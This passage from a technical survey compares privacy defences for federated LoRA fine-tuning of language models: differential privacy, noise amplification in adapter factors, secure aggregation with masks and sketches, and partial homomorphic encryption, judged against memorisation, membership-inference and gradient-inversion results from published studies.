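Differences in the tests probably explain much of the conflict. Wang and Li did not prompt the models with training text, so they would have missed any text that a model reproduces only when given its beginning. Du and colleagues made memorisation easy, because the code had only eight characters and about 90 copies of the sentence made up 0.25% of the training set. Over ten epochs, the model could have trained on the sentence about 900 times. In the federated test by Bossy and colleagues, the model trained on each repeated record 50 times and had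 to reproduce a much longer passage.

LoRA therefore lowers the risk in many settings but does not remove it. It can still memorise a short secret that appears often enough.

### Rank, epochs and amount of data

The advantage of low-rank adapters over full fine-tuning shrinks as the rank grows. Bossy and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.2 3B in ordinary training. The table gives the share of test passages that the model reproduced exactly.

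| Rank | Records without repetition | Records repeated ten times | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37.4% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the increase came after rank 16, while accuracy barely changed until rank 256. However, Bossy and colleagues also lowered the learning rate as they raised the rank. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that membership inference also became more accurate with rank, but levelled off at about rank 50.

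A low rank gives less protection against membership inference than against copying, so a model that never repeats its training text can still reveal whose data it was trained on. At rank 4, the model in the table reproduced none of the repeated records, but the best attack in LoRA-Leak had an AUC of 0.775 at the same rank. This comparison is only rough because the models and data differed.

More epochs increased the risk in both kinds of training, and in the federated runs memorisation rose with every round. Some federated experiments train for far longer than LoRA-Leak's conservative three epochs. In Ban and Ji's test of shared B matrices, each client made 100 passes through only 300 examples, and nobody measured what the models had memorised.

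The effect of dataset size is less clear. Wang and Li trained GPT-2 Small on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 medical dialogues, but they again let the models write freely, which is a weak test of what a model reveals. A small clinic's records may be the most exposed, since models usually overfit more when they have few examples, but these studies do not test that in a federation.

### When a client tries to increase memorisation

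*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious client can make the shared model memorise another client's secret without seeing it.

They also claim that a version of the attack gets past differential privacy, but their results do not support this for any meaningful privacy budget. In a test on GPT-2 Small that ranked the true secret among other candidates, the secret never came first at ε = 10, 100 or 500. It came first only when the noise was so small that the paper lists ε as infinite, meaning there was no privacy guarantee. The models with finite budgets were also far less useful, with validation losses between 3.8 and 4.8, compared with 0.7 for the model with the least noise.

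## Adding noise for a formal privacy guarantee

Researchers tested the defences described so far against particular attacks, and a better attack might get past them. Differential privacy (DP) limits what any attack can learn. The training procedure adds random noise, so that its result would have been almost as likely if any one record had been left out.

### What the guarantee promises

A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

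Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The allowance δ covers rare cases in which that limit fails.

The definition limits how well membership inference can work. If S is the set of results that lead an attacker to conclude that a record was in the training data, the attacker's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker can find at most 2.7% of the training records at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3. At ε = 6 the limit is above 99%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Real attacks usually fall well short of these limits. The best LoRA-Leak attack may have found about 10% of the records at the same false-positive rate, which the guarantee alone would rule out only if ε were about 2.3 or lower.

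The allowance δ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record out of 10,000 satisfies the definition with δ = 1/10,000 and ε = 0.

### Clipping and noise, step by step

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In each training step, the client does the following:

1. It draws a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient g for each one.
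2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
4. It divides by the batch size and takes an ordinary training step with the result.

After clipping, one record can change the sum by at most C. The noise is proportional to C, so the noise multiplier σ determines how well the noise hides that change.

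Larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient. With σ = 0.99 and C = 2, each number in that gradient carries noise of about 0.01 for a batch of 200 records and about 0.12 for a batch of 16. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that the usefulness of DP-SGD for language models depends on very large batches.

Every step uses up some of the privacy budget. A program called a privacy accountant calculates how much noise a run needs, given ε, δ, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch. Sun and colleagues calculated that 10,000 steps on the sentiment dataset SST-2, with batches of 200, need σ = 0.99 for ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Under a bound in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so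 four times as many steps need about twice the noise for the same ε.

Calculations based only on the noisy gradients use no more of the privacy budget, a property called post-processing. The server can therefore average or compress the noisy updates freely.

The adapter's scaling factor, α, also matters because it multiplies the whole adapter, including the noise it has absorbed. A larger α helps records whose gradients are shorter than C, because it lengthens those gradients relative to the noise. For records whose gradients already reach C, it works like a higher learning rate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* raised α from 32 to 512 instead of raising the learning rate, on the grounds that noise on the gradients does not grow with α, but Sun and colleagues found that noise did more damage as α grew.

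### Whom the guarantee protects, and from whom

The definition above protects one record, which suits a hospital that holds thousands of notes. But a patient may have several notes, and a budget of ε = 1 per note becomes ε = 10 for a patient with ten.

Client-level DP protects all of a client's records together. The two datasets in the definition differ by one whole client, and the limit C applies to the client's complete update. Client-level DP suits phones because each phone usually holds one person's data. Hiding a whole client takes more noise than hiding one record, so client-level DP works best when the noise is spread over many clients' updates.

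Results also depend on whether a trusted server or each client adds the noise. With 100 clients in a round, the average has ten times as much noise when the clients add it as when the server does.

Two papers can therefore report the same ε for very different protection. Liu and colleagues give one ε against outsiders who see the finished model and another, √(N/q) times as large, against the server, where N is the number of clients and q is the share taking part in each round. The factor is 4 in their image experiments, where half of the eight clients take part in each round, and 10 in their language experiments, where a fifth of the 20 clients do. If the listed values are the ones against outsiders, as their theorem suggests, a listed ε of 1 in a language experiment means an ε of 10 against the server.

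*DEeR* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses client-level DP with 12 clients and sets δ to 1/12. A procedure that published all the data of one randomly chosen client would satisfy DP with that δ, so the reported ε values are weak evidence of a client's safety. Each client also adds only a twelfth of the required noise variance. The sum of the uploads has the full amount, but a server that sees the uploads separately gets much less noise in each one.

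In *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication*, Kuo, Raje and colleagues (2024) used client-level DP with a trusted server. They trained on Reddit posts with ten clients per round, but calculated ε as if 1,000 had taken part. This is a common way to estimate how a large federation would perform. It does not show what ten clients could achieve at that ε, because the noise in the average is inversely proportional to the number of clients.

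### How two factors amplify the noise

If a client adds noise N_B to B and N_A to A, the adapter becomes

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A.

The terms BN_A and N_BA are *linear noise* because each contains one noise matrix. The term N_BN_A is the *product noise*, which causes noise amplification.

Suppose the weight matrix has m rows and n columns, and each noise entry has standard deviation σ. Each entry of N_BN_A is a sum of r products, each with variance σ⁴, so the squared size of N_BN_A averages mnrσ⁴. The squared size of noise added directly to the full matrix would average mnσ². The product noise is rσ² times as large by this measure, so it alone exceeds the direct noise once σ is above 1/√r, which is 0.25 at rank 16. The linear terms add nσ²‖B‖² and mσ²‖A‖².

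In *DP-FedLoRA*, Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) measured the variance of the noise in the combined adapter. It was 37.9 at rank 8 and doubled each time the rank doubled, reaching 605.8 at rank 128. At rank 32, moving from Llama-2-7B to the 13-billion-parameter version raised the variance from 151.5 to 237.5, a factor of 1.57, which is almost exactly the ratio of the two models' matrix sizes.

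Product noise dominated because the clients clipped the finished factors to a length of 0.1 before adding noise to them. The true change BA could then be no longer than 0.01, while a variance of 37.9 corresponds to noise with a length of about 6. The model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 44.64% without privacy to 42.45%. Xu and colleagues see this as a modest drop, but they list no score for the untuned model, so the result may show only that a large model tolerates this noise even if its adapter has learned little. The score on CRASS, a test of counterfactual reasoning, fell much further, from 38.09% to 22.73%. Xu and colleagues also used a very loose privacy budget, ε = 25, in a formula for a single upload of each factor, although clients upload repeatedly over 200 rounds.

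In each DP-SGD step, the noise added to the factors is the learning rate times σC, divided by the batch size. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the settings in the earlier example, this is about 0.001, so the product noise within a step is negligible. Sun and colleagues estimate that LoRA produces about three times as much noise as full fine-tuning, but they compare raw noise at σ = 0.99, before this scaling.

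The noise builds up over many steps. If training corrected none of it, 10,000 steps at three clients with regular averaging would leave noise of about 0.06 in each number, or about 0.29 at C = 10, the largest limit Sun and colleagues tried. The threshold for their rank of 8 is 0.35, so whether product noise matters in such a run depends on settings that papers often tune separately for each method.

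### Training one factor at a time

FFA-LoRA freezes A, so the only noise term is N_B A. Fed-SB also avoids product noise, because it trains only a small matrix between two frozen ones.

Sun and colleagues tested FFA-LoRA on RoBERTa-Large with rank 8 and three clients. Each client added its own noise to protect individual records. Labels were split very unevenly across clients. On MNLI, which has three labels, each client drew 90% of its examples from a different label. The table gives average accuracy over 20 runs.

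| Budget | MNLI, LoRA | MNLI, FFA-LoRA | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, FFA-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 82.0% | 85.1% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| ε = 6 | 39.5% | 78.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| ε = 3 | 35.8% | 77.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| ε = 1 | 33.8% | 75.1% | 92.1% | 92.5% |

Ordinary LoRA fell to about the level of random guessing on MNLI but lost little on SST-2. Product noise does not fully explain such failures, because it grows with rank and should reduce accuracy most at high ranks. In a separate test on QNLI at ε = 1, ordinary LoRA instead did worse at low ranks, scoring 58% at ranks 2 and 4 and about 81% at ranks 8 and 16. FFA-LoRA scored between 81.9% and 83.0% at all four ranks.

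Freezing A also limits what the adapter can learn. RoLoRA avoids this by alternating between training A and training B from one round to the next. LA-LoRA (Liu et al., ICLR 2026) alternates at every local step. A client updates B with noisy gradients while A stays fixed, then updates A while B stays fixed.

Liu and colleagues say that this eliminates the product noise, but that is true only within a single step. After one step on B and one on A, the adapter is again (B + N_B)(A + N_A), which expands to all four terms. Alternation halves the number of values that receive noise in each step and lets one factor's gradient use the whole clipping limit. Unlike with RoLoRA, however, clients finish each round with different versions of both factors, so averaging them brings back the aggregation mismatch.

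The largest reported gain came from an image test in which eight clients, with four taking part in each round, fine-tuned Swin-B, a pretrained vision model, on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. The data were strongly skewed, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Clients trained rank-16 adapters and the classification head for 100 rounds, taking 20 local steps per round on batches of 16. At ε = 1, LA-LoRA reached 60.68%, which was 16.83 points above RoLoRA's 43.85%. FFA-LoRA scored 39.33% and ordinary LoRA 30.20%.

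Much of that lead probably comes from a smoothing filter that only LA-LoRA used. The filter replaces each number in the noisy gradient with a weighted average of itself and its four nearest neighbours. The table separates the two parts of the method at ε = 3.

| Method on Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 30.64% |
| RoLoRA | 44.18% |
| Ordinary LoRA with the filter | 49.85% |
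| Alternating steps without the filter | 53.07% |
| LA-LoRA (alternating steps and the filter) | 61.97% |

Without the filter, LA-LoRA's lead over RoLoRA is about 9 points instead of 18. The filter roughly halves the standard deviation of independent noise, and it does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it is post-processing. It is less clear why the filter improves accuracy. The columns of most weight matrices have no natural order, so neighbouring columns need not have similar gradients. If their gradients are unrelated, the filter shrinks the signal as much as the noise, and part of its effect may come from acting like a lower learning rate.

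In this test, tightening the privacy budget from ε = 3 to ε = 1 lowered ordinary LoRA's score by less than half a point, so something other than the amount of noise probably kept it at about 30%. On four GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-Base, LA-LoRA scored 0.3 to 2.5 points higher than RoLoRA at ε = 1.

### Choosing the factor layer by layer

RoLoRA and LA-LoRA switch factors on a fixed schedule that is the same for every layer. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, May 2026) introduced AS-LoRA, which chooses the factor to train separately for each layer. Clients score both factors in every layer. A factor scores high if a step on it should reduce the loss a lot, and lower if the loss curves so sharply that the step might overshoot. The server averages the scores over clients and rounds and picks a factor for each layer, at first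 with considerable randomness and later mostly by score.

All clients train the same factor in a given layer, so averaging the factors is still exact. At ε = 3, AS-LoRA scored 80.0% on the MNLI test set drawn from unfamiliar sources, compared with 77.0% when all layers had to train the same factor and 73.7% when each client chose which factors to train. At ε = 1, letting clients choose reduced accuracy to 34.5%, close to guessing.

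The main tests used RoBERTa-large with rank-8 adapters and six clients whose data was moderately skewed, with four runs per method. The table shows the average over six language test sets, two of which come from MNLI.

| Method | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FFA-LoRA | 74.24% | 71.89% |
| RoLoRA | 75.27% | 65.37% |
| AS-LoRA | 82.81% | 77.64% |

AS-LoRA's lead varied across tasks. On QNLI at ε = 1, FFA-LoRA scored 71.95% and AS-LoRA scored 71.52% with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. FedSVD, which trains only B and recomputes the factors at the server with an SVD, scored slightly higher than AS-LoRA on MNLI at the same ε when it recomputed them every fifth round. But the recomputation took 1.8 seconds, about 60 times as long as AS-LoRA's aggregation. In image tests with a larger vision model and three clients, AS-LoRA gained 0.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.8 on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1.

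Measuring the curvature added 160% overhead to the clients' training. Using a less demanding estimate in only the last ten of 100 rounds cut the overhead to 8%, and limiting the measurement to those rounds barely changed accuracy.

Kim, Park and colleagues prove that choosing factors uses no extra privacy budget, because the choice is post-processing. Their argument applies to scores that clients calculate from noisy gradients, but the curvature estimate evaluates the loss on private examples at additional points. Unless clients add noise to those losses too, the stated budget does not cover the scores they upload.

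### Noise that grows with the adapter

Removing the product noise leaves the linear terms. Zhu and colleagues tracked them while 12 clients fine-tuned BiomedCLIP, a medical image-and-text model, on endoscopy images. Both terms grew from round to round, and faster at smaller privacy budgets. Each term is the noise on one factor multiplied by the other factor. The noise stays about the same size, but the factors change during training.

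DEeR trains B and then A in each round, and reshapes the noise added to the factor being trained so that the other factor doesn't amplify it. When clients train B, for example, they draw noise N for the full weight matrix and add NAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ to B. The noise that reaches BA then no longer grows with A.

It is doubtful that DEeR preserves the privacy guarantee when it reduces the noise. Suppose each factor is a single number and A has grown to 10. Noise of size 1 on B becomes noise of size 10 in the product, so DEeR divides the noise on B by 10. But a change of 1 in B also becomes a change of 10 in the product, so the original noise still hides the client's change as well as before, and the reduced noise hides it less. The privacy budget holds only if the client also caps the size of its change to the product. Zhu and colleagues' proof covers the size of the noise but not this condition.

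On OCT-C8, a set of retinal scans, DEeR scored 84.3% at ε = 0.1, compared with 42.2% for ordinary LoRA and 56.2% for FFA-LoRA. The privacy guarantee is weak even at ε = 0.1, because δ is 1/12.

### Why freezing A helps in some studies and not in others

FFA-LoRA's advantage over ordinary LoRA disappeared, with or without privacy, when Kuo and colleagues compared the two at rank 16, using GPT2-Small on Reddit posts and a vision model on Flickr photographs. Both methods still beat full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning suffers under privacy because it has more trainable numbers, each of which receives noise, while clipping limits the total length of the signal.

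| Study | What the guarantee protects | Who adds the noise | Clients per round | FFA-LoRA compared with ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One record | Each client | 3 | Better, by 0.3 to 43 points over five test sets at ε = 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | One record | Each client | 4 | Better, by 0.4 to 13 points at ε = 1 |
| Kim, Park and colleagues | One record | Each client | 6 | Better on average at ε = 3, by 1.1 points |
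| Zhu and colleagues | A whole client | Clients, a share each | 12 | Worse, except on retinal scans at ε = 0.1 |
| Kuo and colleagues | A whole client | The server | 10 or 200 | No better at rank 16 |

Freezing A helped when clients added noise at every local step, but mostly did not when noise was added once per round. One explanation is that freezing reduces the adapter's capacity by the same amount regardless of noise, while its benefit grows with the noise. Two other results fit this explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that FFA-LoRA beat ordinary LoRA only at the smallest privacy budget, which requires the most noise. Kuo and colleagues found that freezing could help at rank 64, where an adapter has more parameters to add noise to, but a much smaller unfrozen adapter did better still. The studies also differ in model, optimiser and skew, and none changed only the source of the noise.

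These differences can affect results more than the choice of method does. On Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 1, FFA-LoRA scored 39.3% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 83.5% in Kim, Park and colleagues' tests. The second team used a different model, milder skew, fewer clients and batches eight times as large.

### Who pays for the noise

Clipping shortens long updates and leaves short ones unchanged, so it affects unusual clients most. Suppose three clients' updates each raise a parameter by 1 and a fourth client's update lowers it by 3. The average change is zero. Clipping at C = 1 shrinks the fourth update to −1, so the average becomes +0.5 and the shared model moves towards the majority even before the server adds noise. The same happens inside a client under record-level DP, where unusual records tend to have the longest gradients.

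Noise also affects small clients more. If a hospital with 10,000 notes and a clinic with 1,000 both sample 2% of their notes at each step, their batches hold 200 and 20 notes. At the same privacy budget, the clinic's average gradient has ten times as much noise. This is a problem because the clinic also has more to gain from federation.

In *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, Luque, López and Sant (2026) measured how often clipping occurs. They trained speech recognition models with 316 simulated clients, each holding recordings of a single speaker in one of eight European languages. With client-level DP and a trusted server, more than 80% of clients exceeded the clipping limit throughout training.

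Clipping also left the updates to the audio part of the model no larger than the noise, because it scales a client's whole update by one factor and the audio updates were about ten times smaller than those to the language part. Separate clipping limits for the two parts gave the audio part stronger protection at about the same accuracy. But the noise multiplier was only 0.1, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 90 for a single round. Luque and colleagues report one error rate for all languages together, so their results do not show whether the most heavily clipped speakers got the worst transcriptions.

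Clients may also want different privacy budgets. In *WinFLoRA* (Kou, Khalil and colleagues, 2026), each client chooses how much noise to add to its adapter, trading accuracy against its own preference for privacy. The server estimates the noise in each upload by finding the main directions that the other clients' updates share and treating whatever lies outside them as noise. It then weights clients in inverse proportion to their estimated noise, so a client with ten times the noise gets a tenth of the weight.

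With ten clients and TinyLlama, WinFLoRA sorted news articles into four topics with 75.2% accuracy, while factor averaging with the same average noise scored 24.6%, no better than guessing. The gap was smaller on GPT2-Large, where WinFLoRA scored 79.8% and factor averaging 65.3%. When clients' average preference for privacy rose from 0.3 to 0.7, TinyLlama's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 30.7%. Kou and colleagues report noise levels instead of values of ε, so these results can't be compared with the budgets in the other studies.

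Clients get more influence on the shared model if they accept less privacy. A clinic that treats HIV patients has good reason to add a lot of noise, and the shared model would learn little from its notes. Kou and colleagues report accuracy averaged over clients, which does not show how accurate the model is for such a clinic. Their noise estimates were within 1% of the true values on average, but the method cannot fully separate noise from unusual data. If two clients add no noise, the one whose patients differ more from other clients' patients will have more of its update outside the shared directions, so the server will give it less weight.

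## Hiding individual updates with cryptography

Privacy noise reduces accuracy, and the loss is greatest when the clients do not trust the server. Those clients can instead use cryptography, which lets the server combine their updates without being able to read them. The combined result is almost unchanged.

### Random masks that cancel

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Suppose three clients want to add up the numbers 5, 2 and 8. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, which one member adds and the other subtracts. All arithmetic wraps round at 100, as a clock does at 12. If clients 1 and 2 share 40, clients 1 and 3 share 17, and clients 2 and 3 share 63, the uploads are:

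| Client | Private number | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +40, +17 | 62 |
| 2 | 2 | −40, +63 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | −17, −63 | 28 |

The uploads add up to 115, which wraps to 15, the true sum. The server learns nothing from a single upload, because a random mask makes every value from 0 to 99 equally likely.

In practice, clients round their updates to whole numbers and add the masks modulo a much larger number. Each pair of clients generates its masks from a short shared seed, so uploads barely grow. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so practical protocols let the remaining clients rebuild them. To weight the average by data, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples before masking, and the server divides the sum by the total number of examples. *Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025) describes pairwise masks for LoRA adapters, including adapters of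 different ranks.

### What the sum still reveals

With only two clients, either one can subtract its own update from the sum and read the other's. In a larger group, the server can isolate one client's update if all the others cooperate with the server or are fake clients that the server created.

Differences in rank can also reduce the number of clients whose updates are summed together. If one hospital trains at rank 16 and everyone else at rank 4, the sum for dimensions 5 to 16 contains only that hospital's update.

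Gradient inversion can also work on the summed updates. If eight clients each take one gradient step on eight sequences, their summed gradients equal the gradient of one batch of 64. The MineGrad attack recovered nearly every token from batches of eight and about half from batches of 64, so masking would roughly halve the share of tokens recovered and hide which client each token came from.

The finished model is the same with or without masks, so membership inference and extraction still work on it. Text memorised by a client's local model can still pose a risk unless averaging removes it, although Bossy and colleagues argue that such memorisation is harmless when participants see only the combined model. Masking also prevents the server from checking individual updates for sabotage.

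### Which combination rules need only sums

Masks work with any aggregation rule in which each client can compute its own contribution and the server only adds the contributions. The papers do not sort their methods this way, but whether masks work with a method follows from its formula.

| Rule | What the server needs | Do adapter-sized sums suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| FedIT, FedRot-LoRA | The sum of the B matrices and the sum of the A matrices | Yes, but the aggregation mismatch remains |
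| FFA-LoRA, RoLoRA, CFLoRA | The sum of whatever the clients trained that round | Yes, and the average is exact |
| Fed-SB | The sum of the small matrices R | Yes, and the average is exact |
| FlexLoRA, FedEx-LoRA | The average of the products BA | No, the clients must mask full matrices |
| FLoRA, FedPA-LoRA with exact reconstruction | Every client's A and B | No |

Masks cannot make stacking private. Each client could put its factors in its own slot of a large matrix of zeros and mask the whole matrix, but the sum would be the stack, so the server could read every adapter. In FLoRA, the server also sends this stack to all clients. Xu and colleagues stack adapters too, so their clients' only protection from the server is the noise they add beforehand.

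The average of the products is a sum, but masking the products requires much more communication. Random masks destroy the low-rank structure, so each client would have to send every entry of the full matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that is 128 times as many numbers as a rank-16 adapter contains.

### A sketch instead of the full matrix

A random sketch can recover the average product from much smaller sums. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedASK, which takes two uploads per round. Let Δ be the average of the clients' changes.

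1. All clients generate the same random matrix Ω, with ℓ columns. Client i computes B_i(A_iΩ) and uploads it.
2. The weighted sum of these uploads is ΔΩ, whose columns are ℓ random mixtures of the columns of Δ. The server finds a matrix Q of perpendicular unit columns that spans the same directions, and sends it out.
3. Client i uploads (QᵀB_i)A_i. The weighted sum is QᵀΔ.
4. The server multiplies by Q. The result equals Δ if the mixtures covered every direction in Δ. An SVD then cuts it to rank r.

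The randomised version of FedPA-LoRA by Jeon and colleagues uses the same two sums, but the server computes them from individual adapters. Neither method, as described, uses masks, but masking would change the result only through rounding, because both uploads affect it only through their sums.

In the earlier sign-flip example, with Ω = (1, 1), the first client computes A₁Ω = 1 and sends (1, 0). The second client computes −1, multiplies it by its B of (−1, 0) and also sends (1, 0). The second round of uploads then recovers the shared change exactly, whereas averaging the factors gave zero. In the other example, where the average is half the identity, one random column gives the same matrix of quarters as factor averaging, and two columns give the exact answer.

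The required width ℓ depends on how much the clients' directions differ. Wen and colleagues prove that the sketch is exact if ℓ is at least two more than the number of independent directions across all the clients' B matrices. Ten unrelated rank-16 adapters have up to 160 directions, so ℓ = 162 guarantees an exact sketch. The table gives each client's upload for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

| Masked upload | Numbers sent | Is the average exact before the cut to rank 16? |
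|---|---|---|
| A and B separately | 131,072 | No |
| Two-step sketch, ℓ = 16 | 131,072 | Only if the average has rank 16 or less |
| Two-step sketch, ℓ = 162 | 1,327,104 | Yes |
| Full matrix | 16,777,216 | Yes |

The narrow sketch may be enough in practice. Wen and colleagues compared the reconstructed update with the true average for 2 to 20 clients, using a sketch no wider than the adapter's rank. The cosine similarity was within about 10⁻⁷ of 1, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for factor averaging. This is probably because clients start from the same A and barely change it, which keeps the average close to rank r.

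That may not hold for clients that differ more. In *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*, the best rank-r approximation kept 94.6% of the average update's energy, so any adapter of that rank would lose at least 5%.

*SeFoRA* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues, 2026) needs only one upload. Each client sends ΔW_iΩ and ΨΔW_i, where ΔW_i is its update and Ψ is a second random matrix with k rows. The server uses the sum of the clients' ΨΔW_i to estimate what FedASK gets from its second upload.

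Skipping that step makes the estimate less reliable. The bound on the expected squared error contains the factor 1 + r/(k − r − 1), which is 2 if k = 2r + 1. The experiments used k = 18 at rank 16, which makes the factor 17, though actual errors can be far below the bound. With these settings, the upload is 139,264 numbers, only 6% more than the adapter.

With 30 clients whose maximum ranks were 8, 16 or 256, SeFoRA's accuracy was only 0.3 to 1.3 points below that of FlexLoRA's full-matrix averaging on three image datasets. On DomainNet, with ranks up to 16, it was over three points above FlexLoRA's.

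Xia and colleagues note that adding sketches allows secure aggregation, but leave it to future work. They let clients with low ranks save traffic by sending A and B instead of the sketches, which would defeat secure aggregation by showing the server those clients' individual adapters.

### Combining masks with privacy noise

Masks do not limit what the sum reveals, so clients that want a formal privacy guarantee still need to add noise. But masks make it safer for each client to add only its share of that noise, as clients do in DEeR, because the server never sees an individual upload unmasked.

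FedASK's privacy theorem also sets the noise variance in inverse proportion to the number of clients. The theorem covers only the final shared matrices, so its ε does not bound what a server learns from separate uploads. Masks would hide those uploads, and the ε would then apply to the server too, as long as no client colludes with it. If one of three clients does, the two can subtract that client's noise, which leaves only two thirds of the variance.

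FedASK does not need its sketch when it trains with differential privacy. Clients then keep A fixed for the round and train only B, so one masked sum of the B matrices gives the exact average. The server can run the same SVD on that average, which may still be useful because it updates both factors from round to round. At ε = 1, FedASK scored 22.7% on GSM8K with Llama-2-13B, compared with 14.2% for FFA-LoRA and 15.5% for factor averaging. Without differential privacy, FedASK scored 50.0%.

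None of these papers measures the overhead and accuracy loss from using masks and formal privacy noise together. Bossy and colleagues timed secure aggregation of LoRA adapters without differential privacy and reported minimal overhead and no loss of accuracy. They separately added Gaussian noise to a finished adapter, which gave no better trade-off between memorisation and accuracy than LoRA alone.

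### Encrypting part of the adapter

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as computing on the originals. If only the clients hold the key, the server can combine encrypted adapters without seeing the uploads or their sum.

Encryption makes the updates larger. To limit this, *FedShield-LLM* (2025) prunes the adapters before encrypting them. *SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, ICLR 2026) encrypts only a few columns of A and leaves B readable. It protects A because A acts directly on the client's inputs. It encrypts whole columns because column j of BA depends only on column j of A, so even one encrypted entry in that column of A would make the whole column of BA encrypted.

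Each client scores column j by multiplying the sum of the absolute values of the column's entries by the Euclidean norm of x_j, the vector of values that input feature j takes in the client's data. The score estimates how much worse the model would perform without the column, and computing it takes only one forward pass.

Clients with different ranks can agree on columns because rank changes the number of rows in A, not the number of columns. They still have to coordinate. If each client chose alone, any column that one of them encrypted would have to stay encrypted in the average, and the encrypted part would grow with every client. The negotiation works as follows:

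1. Each client sends its preferred columns and their scores under order-preserving encryption, which lets the server rank values without reading them.
2. The server starts with the clients that can afford the least encryption. It picks columns that these clients want, that many clients want, or that have the highest scores. It tunes the mix to protect the worst-covered client.
3. It adds more columns for clients with larger budgets, so each larger set contains the smaller ones.
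4. Clients move the chosen columns to the right-hand end of A, so that the encrypted blocks line up.

In the main experiments, 50 clients used ranks from 8 to 32 and encrypted 0.125% to 0.5% of the columns, which is 4 to 16 of the 3,200 columns in an OpenLLaMA-3B A matrix. The server averages each column over the clients that supplied it and returns the encrypted part for the clients to decrypt.

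### How much protection a few columns give

Liu, Yan and colleagues ran the DAGER attack on OpenLLaMA-3B with rank-256 adapters. The attack recovered nothing when clients encrypted 0.125% of the columns, so the team lowered the encrypted share to about 0.03%. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, out of 100, for text from SST-2.

| Sequences in the batch | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 95.2 | 61.1 | 10.3 |
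| Weak noise, standard deviation 0.001 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 68.6 |
| SHE-LoRA | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

These results probably overstate the protection. A token that passes DAGER's weighted-sum test still passes after the attacker deletes the same coordinates from its vector and from the gradient's rows. Hiding four of 3,200 columns leaves 3,196 coordinates to test, far more than the number of tokens in a short batch. Moving columns makes this harder, but most columns stay in place if clients only swap the chosen ones with those at the end. Liu, Yan and colleagues do not report testing an attack adapted in this way. The noise results are also odd, since noise should not make recovery from larger batches easier.

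They also ran seven membership attacks on Qwen3-4B. The AUC was between 0.74 and 0.83 when the attacker could read all parameters, and between 0.60 and 0.65 when 0.1% of them were hidden. The lower range measures what the server can infer. Clients decrypt the complete model, so they and the model's users can still run the stronger attacks.

Encryption should not affect accuracy much, and SHE-LoRA stayed within 1.6 points of ordinary LoRA on six benchmarks with Qwen3-4B. The comparison with other federated methods is less informative because the MMLU scores, 28.2% for SHE-LoRA and 27.4% for FlexLoRA, are close to the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

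### The cost of encryption

Compared with encrypting the whole adapter, SHE-LoRA cut encryption time on OpenLLaMA-3B by 99.87%, from 311–653 seconds to under a second. It also cut traffic by 99.71%, from over 18 GB to roughly 50 MB. Other tests in the same paper took longer, with 2.67 seconds for 0.125% of the columns and about 53 seconds for 0.5%. The overhead also rises steeply with model size.

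| Model, 0.125% encrypted | Encryption time | Encrypted data | Time to add noise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 2.7 s | 23 MB | 0.05 s |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.5 s | 36 MB | 0.09 s |
| Llama-30B | 149 s | 289 MB | 0.27 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 242 s | 386 MB | 0.46 s |

The 23 MB for OpenLLaMA-3B holds only 1,664 numbers. That count implies one adapted matrix in each of 26 layers. If so, the whole unencrypted adapter would take about 5 MB at 16-bit precision.

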